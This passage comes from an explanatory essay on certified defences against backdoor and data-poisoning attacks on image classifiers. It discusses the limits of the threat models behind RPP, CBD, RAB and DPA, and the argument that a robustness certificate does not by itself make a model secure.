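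They also exclude attackers who control the training procedure or change the finished model. If a company downloads a network and fine-tunes it on its own photographs, for example, the network may already contain a backdoor, which RPP cannot remove by deleting training images. CBD suits that situation better.

The threat model also excludes attackers who can poison the calibration set. Lin and colleagues set aside backdoors that the preliminary model has not learned, because they think an attack has largely failed if its success rate on that model is low. But if the company later trains a larger network or trains for longer, the final model might learn a trigger that the preliminary model missed.

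The theory covers only Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates, and Lin and colleagues leave other kinds of noise to future work. Their two tests against attackers who know the defence are meant as examples, and they do not claim to cover all such attackers.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates are not ready for practical use. Their paper is about adversarial examples, but its main objections also apply to poisoned data. Users cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has attacked a particular input, practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification methods, and the word "guaranteed" can lead people to expect more protection than they get.

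The last objection applies especially well to RPP, because a reader could easily mistake a reported "certification" rate of 99% for the share of attacks the theorem covers.

A valid certificate gives a lower limit that no attack within its assumptions can reduce. RAB's 24% on CIFAR-10 is low, but it holds for every trigger pattern of size 0.1 or less on the same number of training images, including patterns nobody has tried. An empirical rate is measured only on attacks that have been tried, so a new attack could lower it.

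A certificate's usefulness depends on whether the defender has reason to believe its assumptions. The size of an unknown trigger is nearly impossible to check. The number of poisoned samples is sometimes easier to bound, because a company may know how many photographs it bought from each supplier. If one untrusted supplier provided 20 and the rest are trustworthy, DPA's limit on poisoned samples follows from the purchase records.
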